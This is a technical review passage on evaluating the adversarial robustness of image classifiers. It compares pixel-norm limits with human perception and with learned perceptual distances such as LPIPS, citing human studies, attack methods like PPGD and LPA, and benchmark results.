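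The usual reply, from Carlini and colleagues, is that a model that fails within a small ball will also fail against less restricted attackers. This holds only if those attackers can control the image's values precisely enough. The combined budget is smaller than either ball, so a failure within it is more serious than a failure within only one of them, and a pass rules out fewer attacks. The limits are also easy to measure, so two laboratories can check that they used the same ones without agreeing on what looks suspicious to a viewer or which rotations are realistic.

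RobustBench defended the study of norm limits in 2020 by pointing to uses such as transfer learning and interpretability, not all of which involve an attacker. It also cited work on robustness to unseen perturbations, but the evidence for that benefit is mixed. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports that a large model trained against L-infinity attacks beat the previous best accuracies of L-infinity-trained models by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 under L1 attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) found that training against norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change properties such as colour, but that training against most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-limited ones. Tramèr and Boneh's rotation result shows that training against norm-limited attacks can add very little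 robustness to a particular kind of change.

People who perturb their own photographs to disrupt deepfake training, as in the MetaCloak-JPEG study, have a reason to keep the changes small because they want the pictures to remain presentable. A per-value cap and an L2 limit at least roughly describe that aim, although someone might still prefer a visible change in a dark corner to a faint one across a face.

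The L2 limit needs particular care in tests of models that take an image and return text, because their input images can be much larger than CIFAR-10 images. Sun and colleagues' pilot test of a document-reading model used a per-value cap of 8/255, the usual cap for CIFAR-10. On a colour page of 1,024×1,024 pixels, that cap allows an L2 length of up to 55.6, compared with 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. Adding the usual CIFAR-10 L2 limit of 0.5 would reduce an evenly spread change to 0.07 of an intensity level per value. Rounding to the nearest level would erase that change, and the model would pass the test on an unaltered image.

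## Where do the norm limits disagree with human vision?

The L-infinity and L2 norms depend only on the sizes of the changes to an image's values. Shuffling these changes among the values or reversing some of their signs leaves both norms the same. What people see also depends on how the changes are arranged and on the original picture, so two perturbations with equal norms can look very different. A change with very large norms can be hard to notice, and a change within the limits can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

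### Equal norms that look different

A faint pattern is harder to see on a busy background than on a plain one. Vision scientists call this masking, and it is strongest when the background has detail of about the same size and orientation as the pattern. If an attacker randomly raises or lowers every value by eight levels, the change produces visible grain in a smooth sky but is very hard to find in grass, where neighbouring pixels already differ by dozens of levels.

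The structural similarity index (SSIM), a common formula for comparing two images, takes some account of masking. It compares the images in small windows. For matching windows a and b, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σab, the score is

SSIM = (2μaμb + c₁)(2σab + c₂) / ((μa² + μb² + c₁)(σa² + σb² + c₂)).

The constants c₁ and c₂ are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. The terms with μ compare brightness, and the terms with σ compare contrast and pattern. The image's score is the average over all windows. It is 1 for identical images and lower for less similar ones.

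Random noise of eight levels leaves a window's mean about the same and adds (8/255)² to its variance. For a typical patch of each kind, the formula gives:

| | Smooth sky | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the original values, in levels | 1.3 | 38 |
| Change to each value, in levels | 8 | 8 |
| SSIM | 0.49 | 0.98 |

Visibility also depends on how fine a pattern is. Fineness is usually measured in cycles per degree, the number of light-and-dark pairs that fit into one degree of the viewer's field of view. People see faint patterns best at roughly two to five cycles per degree, and much less well at 20. On a screen with four pixels per millimetre, viewed from 60 centimetres, one degree covers about 42 pixels. Stripes one pixel wide have 21 cycles per degree, and stripes five pixels wide have about four. At the same strength, both patterns have the same norms, but the wider stripes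 are much easier to see.

The display also affects visibility, since enlarging the image four times brings the fine stripes down to about five cycles per degree, where people see them well. At this viewing distance, smoothing pixel-sized noise into blobs five pixels across could make it more visible at the same norm, although Duhme and colleagues note that researchers often consider smoothness desirable in imperceptible perturbations.

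People are more sensitive to fine detail in brightness than to fine detail in colour, which is why JPEG files usually store colour at a lower resolution. Green contributes about 72 per cent of the brightness of a grey pixel, red 21 per cent and blue 7 per cent. Raising all three values by eight levels therefore changes the pixel's brightness more than twice as much as raising red and blue by eight and lowering green by eight. Yet the two changes have the same L2 norm and the same maximum change per value.

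In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give a more extreme pair. They replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 length of 19, and then added random noise of the same length to the original photograph. They call the noise imperceptible, though on a 224×224 image it would change each value by about 12 levels, which might show as grain against a smooth background. The goldfinch would still be easy to recognize.

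### Large norms that are hard to notice

Shifting a 32×32 image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, one pixel to the right swaps black and white at every pixel, but a viewer still sees the same fine stripes. The change has an L-infinity norm of 1 and an L2 norm of √3,072, or 55.4, the largest distances possible between two valid images of this size. The L2 norm is 111 times the usual limit of 0.5.

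With wider stripes, the shift changes only the columns at the edges of the stripes:

| Stripe width, in pixels | Share of values changed | L-infinity norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 55.4 |
| 4 | 25% | 1 | 27.7 |
| 16 | 6.25% | 1 | 13.9 |
| No stripes | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The norm of a one-pixel shift therefore depends on how much fine contrast the picture has. Softer stripes, with values of 0.4 and 0.6, would still change by 51 levels at each edge, more than six times the usual cap.

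Photographs give similar results. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two CIFAR-10 pictures, a dog and a horse, that a model misclassified after slight rotations and shifts. In each picture, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, the L2 length of the change was at least 15.83, and the largest change to a single value was at least 0.87. SSIM is also a poor measure of such changes because it compares windows at fixed positions. The two versions of the horse had an SSIM score of only 0.36.

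A change in lighting also has large norms. Adding 0.1 to every value makes a photograph slightly brighter, provided no value was above 0.9. Each value changes by 25.5 levels, and the L2 length of the whole change is 5.5 for a 32×32 colour image and 38.8 for a 224×224 one.

A norm-limited test doesn't cover any of these changes. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that models hardened against L-infinity perturbations remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts, as Tramèr and Boneh's rotation test in the previous section showed.

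### Is closeness in a norm necessary or sufficient?

Sharif and colleagues consider whether a norm limit is necessary and whether it is sufficient for similarity. It is necessary if every altered image that looks like the original satisfies it, and sufficient if every image that satisfies it looks like the original. Rotations and shifts show that the usual limits aren't necessary, so the researchers tested whether they are sufficient, in three online studies with 399 participants in total, all in the United States.

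Participants labeled images rather than judging how similar two images looked, because images can be similar in many ways. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images, and different groups saw different versions of the images. If one group sees a cat where another sees a dog, the two versions can't look alike.

One group saw unaltered images, and another saw adversarial images designed to fool only a model. The third saw images designed to fool people too, with the same or a similar norm. For the digits, a member of the team made these by hand in a photo editor. For the photographs, the attack used SSIM, raising the similarity to the original for the second group and lowering it for the third. The percentages show how often participants chose the original label:

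| Change | Images | Participants | Unaltered | Designed to fool the model | Designed to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% of pixels on average | Handwritten digits | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 length of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Cap of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last two columns are the most useful to compare because their norms are about the same but people's answers are very different. Participants who saw the third set of digits were also confident, with an average rating of 4.19 out of 5, so they saw a clear but different digit. Confidence in the third set of photographs was only about 3, so many of those images had probably become hard to recognise rather than clearly showing something else.

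The limits for photographs were large. An L2 length of 6 is 12 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and a cap of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accept that a lower limit might be enough to keep images similar, though it might also prevent attacks from fooling the model. The studies also measured recognition, which is a weaker requirement than invisibility because someone can see obvious noise in a picture of a frog and still recognize the frog.

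Other experiments have tested appearance more directly. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 students and researchers looked at sets of up to 20 related images and picked the five closest to a source image. Their choices were consistent with one another but gave a different ranking from the L1 norm. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no pixel norm from p = 0 to infinity fitted human perception, and neither did SSIM or distances between a deep network's features. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), by Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, also says that the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms don't correlate with human judgement. They published a database of people's ratings of adversarial images and used it to test 15 possible replacements for the norms.

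### Changes within the budget that alter the right label

An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's label but not the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues studied the reverse, which they call an invariance-based adversarial example. The perturbation changes what people see, but the model's label stays the same and is now wrong.

For a given picture, let ε\* be the size of the smallest change that turns it into a recognisable picture of something else. If the limit is larger than ε\*, a model that is robust within it must give that new picture the old label. If the limit is smaller, the model may still fail on larger changes that don't alter the subject, such as the shifted stripes. Tramèr and colleagues show that no limit avoids both errors unless the distance measure always puts pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes.

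They also prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as classifying the images perfectly, because anyone who had the measure could label a new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

#### Digits

To test this on people, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 handwritten digits for each norm. For each digit, an automated attack found the closest training digit of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to guide a change within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an editor that enforced the limit.

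Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label:

| Cap | Automated changes | Changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The high rate for hand-made changes at 0.4 shows that the automated attack missed many possible label changes. A separate attack that limited the number of changed pixels succeeded on 55 per cent of digits, changing about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. People gave unanimous labels to 98 out of 100 unmodified digits.

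Tramèr and colleagues then tested a certified model, which had been proven to keep the correct original label for at least 87 per cent of test digits under every perturbation with a cap of 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that cap, the model gave the original label for 96 per cent but agreed with people on only 63 per cent. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people on 12 per cent. The proof is correct, but for some images it guarantees that the model will give the wrong answer.

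Training for robustness made this problem worse. On images whose label had changed for people at a cap of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33 per cent of the time, and a network trained with PGD at that cap never did. Those percentages come from a small number of images, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with caps from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the cap rose. Even networks trained with caps below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training helped, but networks trained with large caps still did worse than the undefended one.

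Caps of 0.3 and 0.4 are much larger than those normally used for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because they were the only images on which models had become robust to such large changes. But they cite other work in which a perturbation capped at 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain.

#### Photographs at the usual cap

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for images whose labels change under attacks within the standard CIFAR-10 cap of 8/255. Their model, which leads RobustBench with a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent, misclassifies 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled all 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled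 the originals.

On average, the people labelled 64 per cent of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44 per cent correctly. The people's average accuracy was 25 per cent lower on the attacked images than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images, 7.3 per cent of the test set, were invalid. In 39 per cent of these, the model and most of the people made the same mistake, so the attack had apparently created a picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object.

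Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent. A substantial share of its apparent errors therefore comes from images that no longer match their labels.

The exact count is uncertain. There were only three labellers, all from the team running the study. They saw the attacked version of each picture first, so memory may have helped them with the original and widened the gap. The model also misclassified 632 of the images without any attack (its standard accuracy was 93.68 per cent), so the 727 may include some pictures that were hard to name from the start.

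Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted, from trends fitted to hundreds of training runs, that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent however much computing power went into training. Their estimate for people is close to this, at 90.46 per cent, but it assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right, so the match may be partly luck.

Robust networks probably make these label changes easier to find. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an experiment in which images made to fool robust networks misled people more easily than images made to fool ordinary ones. In another experiment, images made with ordinary networks fooled people only when they had limited time to look. An ordinary network often fails on a change that means nothing to a person. If a network ignores such changes, an attack has to alter features that people also use. A cap that seems harmless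 in tests of ordinary networks can therefore lead to label changes in tests of robust ones.

### What do LPIPS and SSIM scores show?

Recent papers often report a computed perceptual score alongside the norm. The learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is the most common alternative to SSIM. It works as follows:

1. Feed both images to a trained image network, such as AlexNet, and record its internal activations at several layers.
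2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of activations to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's scaled activations from the other's, square the differences, multiply each by a learned weight and add them up.
4. Average over the positions in each layer, then add the layers together.

LPIPS is 0 for identical images and grows as the images become less alike. Its weights come from people's judgements of which of two distorted image patches looked closer to an original, so it uses past human judgements to predict new ones. SSIM, by contrast, is a fixed formula. Neither score is a human judgement of the images being compared.

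Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, measured both for a set of adversarial images meant to fool detectors of AI-generated pictures. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, measured them for an attack that changes how confident a model appears to be without changing its answer. They also scored two harmless operations for comparison:

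| Change | Cap | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID attack | 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| RAID attack | 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| RAID attack | 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Attack on vision-language models | 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | None | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| Saving as a JPEG at quality 95 | None | 0.006 | 0.967 |

In RAID, the distortion rose steeply with the cap. The step length also tripled between the first and second rows, from 0.01 to 0.03, so the cap may not be the only cause. Scores also varied widely at a fixed cap. At 8/255, the standard deviation of LPIPS was 0.07, nearly as large as the mean, so the cap gives only a rough idea of an image's LPIPS score.

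The crop in the second study is a useful test because it moves edges so slightly that most people would barely notice. The attack and the crop are about equally far from the original by LPIPS, but the crop scores much worse by SSIM, for the same reason that the rotated horse scored badly. Whether the attack changes an image less than a harmless crop therefore depends on the measure.

Eddoubi and colleagues say that a low LPIPS score supports a claim of low measured distortion but doesn't show that people can't see the change. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call their perturbations small but not strictly imperceptible, because people can see some of them on close inspection.

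Some evidence suggests that LPIPS tracks what people notice. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested people on images from seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, including L2 and L-infinity attacks, recolouring and small spatial distortions. LPIPS with AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with how perceptible the changes were. If that figure compares the averages of the 21 groups, it is much weaker evidence about any single image.

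Attackers can also manipulate perceptual similarity scores. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible perturbations can often reverse which of two images a metric rates as more similar to a third, without changing people's judgment.

### Does a second norm help?

Each limit rules out a conspicuous change that the other allows. The per-value cap prevents a single bright dot, and the L2 limit prevents changing every value by the full amount the cap allows.

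Neither limit controls where the changes go. In a 224×224 photograph with a cap of 4/255 and an L2 limit of 3.0, an attacker could brighten a square of 110×110 pixels, about a quarter of the picture, by four levels, with an L2 length of 2.99. On a sky with values of about 0.6, the square would be roughly 6 per cent brighter than its surroundings. People can usually see a sharp edge between large areas that differ by one or two per cent, so the square would probably show. The same changes scattered over grass with random signs would have the same norms but be almost impossible to see.

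Adding a second limit can't help with shifts and rotations either, because a harmless change that exceeds one limit also fails the combination. Sharif and colleagues make the general point that if a condition is unnecessary, requiring it together with any other condition is also unnecessary.

Two limits that are each insufficient could in principle be sufficient together, depending on their sizes. In Sharif and colleagues' study with a cap of 0.1, no perturbation could have an L2 length above 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, so all of those images also satisfied the L2 limit of 6 from the other study. Even with both limits met, people chose the original label only 36 per cent of the time for the images designed to mislead them.

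Adding a tight L2 limit might bring the allowed perturbations closer to what human vision tolerates. Attacks at 8/255 usually move most values by nearly the full cap, which gives an L2 length of about 1.6 on a CIFAR-10 image. An L2 limit of 0.5 would cut the squared length to about a tenth of its value in those attacks, and it would rule out most perturbations like the ones Bartoldson and colleagues showed to people. They didn't test the combination, so the share of images whose labels could still change is unknown. A cap of 2/255 without an L2 limit would be similarly restrictive, because it keeps the L2 length below 0.44. Any improvement would come from allowing only smaller perturbations, since the second norm adds no information about the picture.

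### The defence of norm limits

Norm limits are still useful. Sharif and colleagues stress that their results don't mean earlier adversarial examples were visible. An attack searches for any image that fools the model, so it may not find the most visible perturbation within the limit.

The best argument for a norm limit is that it can be set small enough that no allowed perturbation changes the right label. Every failure within the limit is then a real mistake by the model, even if the norm measures similarity poorly. A shifted or brightened image may fall outside the limit, but this only means that the test doesn't cover it.

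Norm measurements are also easier to reproduce than the alternatives. An LPIPS score depends on the network used to compute it, and an SSIM score depends on choices such as the window size and the treatment of colour. Human studies take much longer, and two groups of people may disagree.

Researchers have rarely chosen norm limits for these reasons. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* surveyed 32 highly cited papers, of which 27 used pixel norms in attacks. Half of the 27 used them because other papers did, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

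The human studies show that the conservative argument fails for digits at a cap of 0.3 and for some CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues propose having people identify the invalid images and excluding them from the benchmark. This keeps the norm limit but makes it less convenient to use. The 727 images came from attacks on one model, and an attack on another model may invalidate different ones, so each new model might need its own human check.

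## Would a learned perceptual distance be a better limit?

A limit on a perceptual distance such as LPIPS allows many inconspicuous changes, like slight warping, that limits on pixel norms exclude. But it is harder to enforce than a per-value cap or an L2 limit, and it guarantees less about the image because it is only as reliable as the network that computes the distance.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed such a limit in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They run an image x through a network, normalise the activations as LPIPS does, and join them into one long list of features, φ(x). The limit allows an altered image x′ if

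D(x, x′) = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε.

This is still an L2 limit, but it applies to the change in the features instead of the change in the pixel values.

The distance D is the square root of the usual LPIPS sum, without the learned weights, so it isn't on the same scale as the LPIPS scores in the previous section. Most of their tests used AlexNet to compute the limit. With AlexNet, D can't exceed √10, or about 3.2, because the sum covers five layers and the squared difference at each position is at most 2. Their usual limit for these tests was 0.5.

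### Why a perceptual limit is hard to enforce

Suppose an image has a single value v, and a network has a single feature, |v − 0.5|, with no normalisation. If the original value is 0.2, the feature is 0.3. A limit of 0.1 on the change in the feature allows any value from 0.1 to 0.3, but also from 0.7 to 0.9.

The value can therefore go from 0.2 to 0.8 without changing the feature, so the limit doesn't cap the change to the pixel. The allowed set isn't convex either, since it contains 0.2 and 0.8 but not their midpoint, 0.5. And 0.5 has two nearest allowed points, 0.3 and 0.7, so its projection isn't unique.

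Shrinking an allowed change can also break the limit. In the example, changing 0.2 to 0.8 is allowed, but halving that change gives 0.5, which is not allowed. The earlier proof that clipping and scaling always satisfy both norm limits relied on shrinking never breaking a limit, so it doesn't apply here. An attack that enforces a perceptual limit and then clips to a cap or the valid range has to check the perceptual limit again.

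### How perceptual attacks work

Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) follows the same pattern as PGD. Near the current image, a small change δ alters the features by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how strongly each feature responds to each value. If g is the gradient of the loss, the best step of perceptual size η is

δ = η (JᵀJ)⁻¹g / √(gᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g).

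If the features were the pixel values, this would be the normalised gradient. Suppose instead that there are two values with a gradient of (1, 1), and the features respond three times as strongly to the first as to the second. The best step is then η × (0.105, 0.949), because the attack makes its largest changes where the features respond least. This step raises the loss by about 1.05η, while a step of the same perceptual size along the gradient would raise it by 0.63η.

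For a 224×224 colour image, JᵀJ has about 23 billion entries. PPGD avoids computing this matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only matrix-vector products to solve the equations approximately.

PPGD then projects the image back to within the limit, using either Newton's method or bisection. Newton's method uses the gradient of D to estimate how far to move the image, and usually takes two or three iterations. Bisection searches along the straight line back to the original. Neither is guaranteed to find the nearest allowed image. When the attacked model also supplies the features, each PPGD step with three Newton iterations takes 12 forward and 11 backward passes through the network, compared with one of each for a PGD step.

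The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) uses a penalty instead. It maximises

L(f(x′), y) − λ × max(0, D(x, x′) − ε),

so exceeding the limit costs more as λ grows. The attack starts with λ at 0.01 and multiplies it by 10 after each round that ends outside the limit, for up to five rounds. If the image is still outside, a projection brings it back.

The projection method matters much more here than in the norm experiments. These are the accuracies of one perceptually trained model on ImageNet-100:

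| Attack | Network that sets the limit | With bisection | With Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | The attacked model | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| PPGD | AlexNet | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| LPA | The attacked model | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| LPA | AlexNet | 4.2% | 2.4% |

The choice between the two methods changes the result by up to 16.5 points, and neither is always stronger. The paper is also inconsistent about which method its other experiments used.

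Liang and colleagues instead used a general solver for constrained problems, which needs no projection formula. They combine the thousands of valid-range conditions into a single number, the length of the list of violations, to make the search faster. The solver stops when the violations are small and no nearby move promises much improvement. They compared it with the earlier attacks on a model trained against a perceptual limit, using the whole ImageNet-100 validation set and a limit of 0.5:

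| Attack | Images outside the limit | Successes within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 0% | 38.5% |
| Fast-LPA | 41.6% | 56.8% |
| LPA | 0% | 97.0% |
| General solver | 0% | 100% |

Fast-LPA is a version of LPA for training that uses less compute and has no final projection. An evaluator who ran only PPGD would report 61.5 per cent robust accuracy for a model whose true robust accuracy is zero. With a different loss function, even the general solver succeeded on only 93.6 per cent of images.

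Liang and colleagues also searched for the smallest perceptual change that fooled the model on each of 85 images. Every change was far below 0.5, and they concluded that 0.5 is too large a limit. But a model's failure within a limit doesn't show that the limit is too large. Whether people can see the change is a better test, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, at the same limit of 0.5, people called the two images different in 9 per cent of pairs for PPGD and 27 per cent for LPA, compared with 4 per cent for identical pairs.

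### Training against a perceptual limit

Laidlaw and colleagues trained networks on Fast-LPA images, a method they call perceptual adversarial training (PAT). They claimed that it protects against attacks the network has never seen. On ImageNet-100, they tested this with a cap of 4/255, an L2 limit of 4.7, an attack on the image's JPEG coding, small spatial warps and recolouring. PAT used none of these in training:

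| Trained against | Unaltered images | Cap | L2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity attacks | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 attacks | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual limit, own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
| Perceptual limit, AlexNet features | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

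The last column counts an image only if the model withstood all five attacks. PAT more than doubled the best earlier figure, but its advantage over L2 training came from the warping and recolouring attacks. It did about the same as L2 training or slightly worse against the JPEG attack and the attacks limited by the cap or by L2 distance.

On CIFAR-10, PAT with AlexNet features reached 27.8 per cent accuracy against four attacks together, compared with 21.4 per cent for training on the strongest of the four for each image. PAT took a quarter of the training time, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.6 per cent, while the other method's was 84.0 per cent.

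The stated training limit is also misleading, because Fast-LPA often exceeds it. When Laidlaw and colleagues added a projection to enforce the limit during training, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network against all four attacks fell from 21.9 to 5.8 per cent. Much of PAT's benefit in that experiment therefore came from training on larger changes than the limit allows.

PAT didn't make the networks robust within the perceptual limit itself. LPA reduced the accuracy of the two ImageNet-100 networks in the table to 2.4 and 1.6 per cent.

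### Is an L1 limit of 1,200 a fair test?

Liang and colleagues used an L1 attack on ImageNet-100 to challenge the claim about unseen attacks. With the sum of the absolute changes limited to 1,200, accuracy fell to 0 per cent for both the L2-trained network and the PAT network with AlexNet features.

An L1 limit of 1,200 lets an attacker change each of the 150,528 values by about two intensity levels. That perturbation has an L2 length of 3.1, so it satisfies both the cap and the L2 limit in the PAT tests. But the attacker can instead turn 400 pixels from black to white, which gives an L2 length of 34.6 and would probably look like scattered bright dots. Liang and colleagues don't report how visible their perturbations were, so some may be more conspicuous than the changes PAT is meant to cover.

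Their own measurements show that the test was severe. For the same PAT network, they estimated the smallest successful change under each norm:

| Norm | Limit in their tests | Median smallest successful change | Limit divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1,200 | 390.6 | 3.1 |
| L2 | 4.7 | 6.88 | 0.68 |
| L-infinity | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.55 |

An L1 limit as strict as the L2 one, relative to the median, would be about 270. At 1,200, a score near zero was almost certain. Because both networks scored zero, the test can't show which is more robust, so it doesn't establish that PAT generalises no better than L2 training. It does refute any claim that PAT protects against every unseen attack regardless of size.

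Their analysis of the perturbations is more informative. They measured ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂, which is higher when the change is more evenly spread, and found that LPA's perturbations resembled those of L2 attacks. This is consistent with the results above, where PAT closely matched L2 training on three of the five attacks. The spread changed when they used a different solver or replaced the L2 norm in D with an L1 norm. Training with one solver may therefore cover only some of the perturbations that the perceptual limit allows.

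### Can attackers fool the distance?

Small pixel changes can make a perceptual distance badly wrong. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested this on NIGHTS, a data set in which people chose which of two images looked more like a reference. The attacker could alter only the reference. The table shows how often each distance agreed with people, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

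| Distance | No attack | Cap 4/255 | L2 limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim, which combines three networks | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% |

*R-LPIPS* (2023) is an adversarially trained version of LPIPS. Croce and colleagues trained CLIP, a network that matches images with text, against perturbations capped at 4/255. This also raised its agreement with people on unaltered images from 87.2 to 92.3 per cent, before any tuning on NIGHTS. But on LPIPS's own data set of distorted patches, none of their distances agreed with people more than 30.2 per cent of the time when images were perturbed within that cap.

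*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* reports that standard attacks also reversed rankings by SSIM and by plain L2 distance, neither of which is learned.

If the learned distance is too large for two images that look alike, the limit excludes a harmless change from the robustness test. In *LipSim* (2023), an attack on 500 ImageNet images raised the average DreamSim distance from 0 to about 0.6, although the images still looked the same to people. If the distance is too small for two images that look different, the limit allows a conspicuous change. This second error is more dangerous because PPGD's step formula favours changes that have little effect on the features.

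LipSim's network comes with a proof of stability. It is 1-Lipschitz, which means that

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

A perturbation with a short L2 length therefore can't move the features far. But a small feature distance doesn't prove that the pixels changed little or that people can't see the change. The proof also relies on an L2 limit, which a perceptual distance was supposed to replace. LipSim is more stable than DreamSim, but every version of it agreed with people less often than DreamSim did on unaltered images.

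In recent comparisons, automatic scores have agreed less well with people than LPIPS did in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.94 using averages for whole groups of images. *SCOOTER* (2025) compares human ratings with automatic scores for attacks that have no norm limit. TOPIQ, the score that agreed best with people, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 on individual images, and the correlation was near zero for three attacks.

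### Norm limits with a perceptual score

When a perceptual score is only reported alongside a norm limit, the norm is still what limits the perturbation. Some papers instead use the score as the constraint. For example, *DASH* (2025) constrains SSIM and finds similar results with LPIPS.

A reported perceptual score can show differences that the norm does not. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* compares two versions of an attack with the same size limit and the same effect on the detector. Mean LPIPS was about 0.24 for one and 0.38 for the other, while SSIM was about 0.96 for both. JPEG compression had a lower LPIPS than the attacks, even though it left visible artefacts.

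The scores can also disagree across studies. The RAID attack at 16/255 had the same mean LPIPS of 0.24, but an SSIM of only 0.63. Eddoubi and colleagues advise readers to treat their images at 16/255 and 32/255 as bounded worst cases. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine image-quality scores because individual scores can disagree and attackers can manipulate them. Nine averages describe the changes more fully but don't limit the change to any particular image.

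Fixed LPIPS cut-offs are less precise than they look because the distance depends on the network used to compute it. Laidlaw and colleagues found that distances from AlexNet tended to be about twice those from ResNet-50. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) treats an LPIPS below 0.2 as similar and one above 0.3 as clearly different, but changing the network could move an image across either cut-off.

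A perceptual score describes only the images that the attack found. Other images within the norm limit may look much worse, and a low score gives no evidence that the model would withstand them. Discarding successful images with high LPIPS after the search and counting the model as robust on them overstates robustness, just as clipping only at the end does.

An evaluator who wants both kinds of limit can add LPA's penalty to the loss and, after every step, project the image to satisfy the per-value cap, the L2 limit and the valid range. The projection enforces these pixel limits exactly, apart from rounding. The evaluator can then check each saved image and reject it if it exceeds the perceptual limit. The evaluator should report the network, layers and weights used to compute the perceptual distance.
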